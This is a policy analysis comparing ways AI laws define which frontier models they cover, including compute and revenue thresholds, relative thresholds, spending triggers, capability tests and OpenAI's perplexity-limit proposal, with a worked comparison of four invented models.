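SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model if the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. It must favour definitions that allow earlier, simpler and more verifiable determinations.

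The current definition passes the first two tests reasonably well. A company plans its compute in advance and knows last year's revenue, and there are only two numbers to check. It fails the third test for compute because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four.

A scheduled review keeps a numerical threshold from going out of date unnoticed, because the department has to report even if it recommends no change. It also gives developers a yearly chance to press their case, and the companies with the most to gain will take part most reliably. The department took comments through a public form until 1 June 2026 and reserved the right to publish them with the senders' names, which makes requests easier to trace than those made in private meetings. But it also told people to leave out confidential and proprietary information, which excludes the training records officials would need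 to judge a compute threshold.

Developers could also influence the review through federal law. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to align with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the state law's purposes. A developer that won a narrow definition in Congress could therefore benefit in California too, even if the federal law left state laws in force.

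### A line that follows the largest training run

Kumar and Manning describe a compute threshold that a regulator would reset regularly, for example every three months. At the start of each period, the regulator would find the most compute used to train any model so far. Any model trained during that period with at least a tenth of that amount would face extra reporting duties. If the largest training run had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the next threshold would be 2 × 10^26.

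The width of the band determines how many models the law covers. In the median forecast, the tenfold band covers 14 to 16 new models a year. A band of about threefold would cover six to eight, and one of about thirtyfold would cover 20 to 24.

Under this design, nobody has to ask for an update, so an established company could no longer burden smaller rivals just by letting an old number stand. But the definition depends on the size of the largest training run, a figure that usually belongs to one company and is kept secret. Suppose officials believed that the largest run took 10^27 operations when it really took 5 × 10^26. They would set the threshold at 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^25, and every model between those two figures would escape the definition. The developers of those models would have no reason to correct the mistake. Officials would also have to decide whether unreleased models count,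 so the law would have to require developers to report their largest runs.

The moving threshold does worse than a fixed one on California's tests. A developer whose training takes six months can't know which threshold will apply at the end, unless the law applies the one in force when training starts. Outsiders would have to verify a competitor's compute as well as the developer's.

Kumar and Manning add that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on where the risk comes from. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when another company trains a larger model.

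### Looking at the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, suggests regulating companies instead of models. The rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Banks and insurers already face many rules of this kind, because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

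The company trigger removes most arguments about counting compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a compute law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If models learn continuously after release, it has to specify whether all the compute used to run them is training. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat a successor trained below the threshold using a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer each question, but in many different ways, and every answer would be worth lobbying over. With a company trigger, lawmakers also don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. If a developer is covered, its small models are covered along with its large ones.

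When a definition depends on spending, companies may try to avoid it through accounting. A company could spread its spending over several subsidiaries, but banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. The definition of which spending counts looks weaker. Their sample text counts work aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could book some of its research as ordinary product engineering.

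The trigger is simple, and a company that sets its own budget knows early whether the trigger will apply. Outsiders can partly check the accounts of listed companies, but those accounts may not separate AI research from other spending, and private companies publish much less.

A more serious objection is that a small company might one day build something very dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier, though they think the leading companies would still need rules of their own. Ziosi lists Ball as now working at OpenAI, but the proposal predates that job and would cover OpenAI, so the move is a poor reason to discount it.

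### Presumptions, designation and derived models

A rebuttable presumption, such as the EU's, makes the exact threshold matter less, because a company unfairly covered by it can contest its own case instead of lobbying to change the threshold for everyone. But outsiders can hardly follow the arguments in these individual cases.

Designation corrects the opposite error by letting officials add a model that falls below the line, so a developer gains less by stopping just short of it. But the developer then has reason to lobby against being named, or to sue as MetLife did. Designation also does badly on California's first test unless officials publish their criteria. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that wants a federal law, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria,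 a developer can't plan for the rule, and nobody outside can tell whether officials apply it evenly.

Some laws have tried to cover small models derived from regulated ones, as New York's did with a distillation clause that the state dropped in March 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, and that the mini model probably took far less than 10^26 operations. A clause on derived models removes the incentive to sell a small copy of a regulated model, but it requires a definition of a copy. The Center for Data Innovation lists distillation alongside quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely), pruning (deleting some of them) and sparse upcycling (turning a trained model into one that uses only part of itself at a time). A clause that names only distillation misses the other three,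 while one that covers any training on another model's output could apply to almost everyone, since the web is full of such text.

### Testing what a model can do

The most direct definition would cover models that can do dangerous things. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks and keep it up to date. This would move the debate out of the legislature and stop developers from avoiding the definition by training more efficiently. Under the proposal, though, the body would also consult the private sector, and the drafting of the EU's code of practice shows how much the outcome depends on who takes part. Developers would have opinions on which tests to use and would know better than anyone which ones their models pass.

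Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different problem, which is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if discovering them triggers legal duties. Governments and the public currently learn about these abilities largely from developers' own tests, so a law like this could reduce the information it depends on. Requiring every large developer to run the tests, or let someone else run them, would weaken that incentive, but the law would also need to define which developers are large.

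Tests also become less useful as models improve. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam published in 2020, was once a standard measure of language models. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. A law that set a threshold of 85% would have singled out GPT-4 when it was released, but two years later it would have treated GPT-4 and much stronger models alike.

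An index that combines many benchmarks goes out of date more slowly than a single benchmark, because its maintainer can add harder tests. Epoch AI maintains one to track progress over time. A law could cover every model that scores within a set distance of the best. This would be a relative threshold based on ability instead of compute. Outsiders could check whether the law covers any model they can use, but a developer would find out only after training. The index's maintainer would also gain a great deal of power over companies whose cooperation it sometimes needs, for instance to test a model before release.

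### A yardstick from the developers

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of its own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each step, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ:

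Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = e^loss

Better predictions give lower values of both. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would have a loss of 0.99, and at 45% the loss would be 0.80. OpenAI measured about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for its latest models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, but Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These commitments would be voluntary, but a shared limit would work like a legal definition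 by determining which models face extra conditions.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a legal threshold, which is that a developer can't escape it by finding a way to train with half the operations, because its model predicts text just as well.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's objections, that a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

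OpenAI's figures support the complaint about later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time, including its move to reasoning models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. The study fitted a linear regression to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open models. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks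 is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Developers could also game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, and the logarithm of zero makes the average loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect subtler versions. A company might also change how it splits text into tokens or train for a slightly different objective, and it could be unclear whether that was cheating. They would want auditors to read the training code and an outside party to settle disputes, and they note that Pachocki names no such party. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits.

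Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's scores because OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. This is fixable, since Ivanov measured open models on material newer than their training data, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. To use it on a closed model, the third party would need access to the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom release.

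A cap on text prediction doesn't look like an attempt to write a rule convenient for OpenAI. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, so a cap would restrict progress that is going well for the company. OpenAI also showed its rivals where it stands. But the choice of measure still favours some developers, because a cap on text prediction would least restrict companies whose strength is reinforcement learning. No one can say which developer it would burden most until somebody proposes a number.

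Experience with voluntary limits is a better reason for caution. In a summary of its federal proposals, ARI claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. That is a campaigner's judgement, but a limit that developers define, measure and enforce themselves has no protection against retreat or evasion.

### Four models under five definitions

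Four invented models show how far the definitions disagree:

- A company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and has no larger one.
- A company with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26.
- A large developer distils its own 3 × 10^26 model into a smaller one, using 5 × 10^24.
- A company publishes the weights of a 3 × 10^25 model under a licence that bars commercial use.

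The relative threshold covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Assuming that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25.

| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first written | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25, $10 billion revenue | Systemic risk presumed | Outside | Outside | Inside |
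| 1.2 × 10^26, $200 million revenue | Systemic risk presumed | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Distilled, 5 × 10^24 | General-purpose, ordinary duties | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Open weights, 3 × 10^25 | Systemic risk presumed | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The EU and the states treat the first model differently because their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Under SB 53, a $10 billion company has no duties, while a company with a fiftieth of its revenue is covered. A trigger based on research spending would probably reverse this. The larger company would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and the smaller one would not be unless investors had given it that much to spend.

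All five definitions cover the second model, but the duties differ. In the EU the company has the full systemic-risk duties. In California it has only the lighter ones, because its revenue is below $500 million. Coverage under the original RAISE Act depends on the price of computing. The run takes about 67 million chip-hours, which costs $135 million at $2 an hour. Below about $1.48 an hour, the run would cost less than the Act's $100 million floor, and the Act would not cover the model.

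Only New York's original text covers the distilled model, through a clause the legislature later removed. The other definitions count the 5 × 10^24 operations and leave out the parent model. In California, the developer has duties only because of the parent model. The Commission is the only authority under these laws that could add the distilled model without new legislation, by designating it.

The open-weight model is covered as a systemic risk in the EU and isn't covered elsewhere. Its licence doesn't affect either result. The licence bans commercial use, so it fails the EU's conditions for open source, but a model with systemic risk couldn't use the open source exemption anyway. The licence would matter only if the company persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk. The company would then face the ordinary duties, without the open source exemption.

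The results under the relative threshold depend on the assumed size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast put two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026. If the largest run were exactly 10^27, the threshold would be 10^26 and the first model would fall outside it. If the largest run were 2 × 10^27, the second would fall outside too, even though neither model had changed.

### Discretion as a target

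Most of these designs leave a decision to someone, and developers can lobby whoever makes it. Silicon Valley Bank got its most valuable relief through technical rulemaking after Congress had voted, and the EU made its largest concession on modified models in guidelines. Critics of flexible definitions can reasonably argue that a crude number in a statute is at least changed in public.

One reply is that a fixed number also involves discretion, because leaving it unchanged is a decision. As more models exceed the threshold, the law covers more of them without a vote. Lobbying can also influence legislatures. Within a single summer, California's legislature narrowed SB 53 in response to opposition.

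Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead reduce the number of decisions. They doubt that even an expert regulator could keep a compute threshold useful by updating it, because training compute may become a worse guide to ability no matter how often the threshold changes. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it. A spending trigger would therefore need fewer revisions, giving developers fewer opportunities to apply pressure.

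Discretion is also easier to defend when officials must publish their criteria, the requests they received and their reasons. This helps outsiders detect capture, though published standards give companies grounds to sue, as in the MetLife case.

Better data would help officials resist bad arguments. The CFTC could defend its swap threshold because firms had to report their trades. An AI law could likewise require confidential compute reports for models above a low threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, and impose costly duties only above a higher one. Officials could then work out for themselves which models a proposed change would exempt, instead of depending on the developer asking for it. Companies would lobby over the reporting threshold too, but they would have less to gain, since a short report costs far less than a safety programme.
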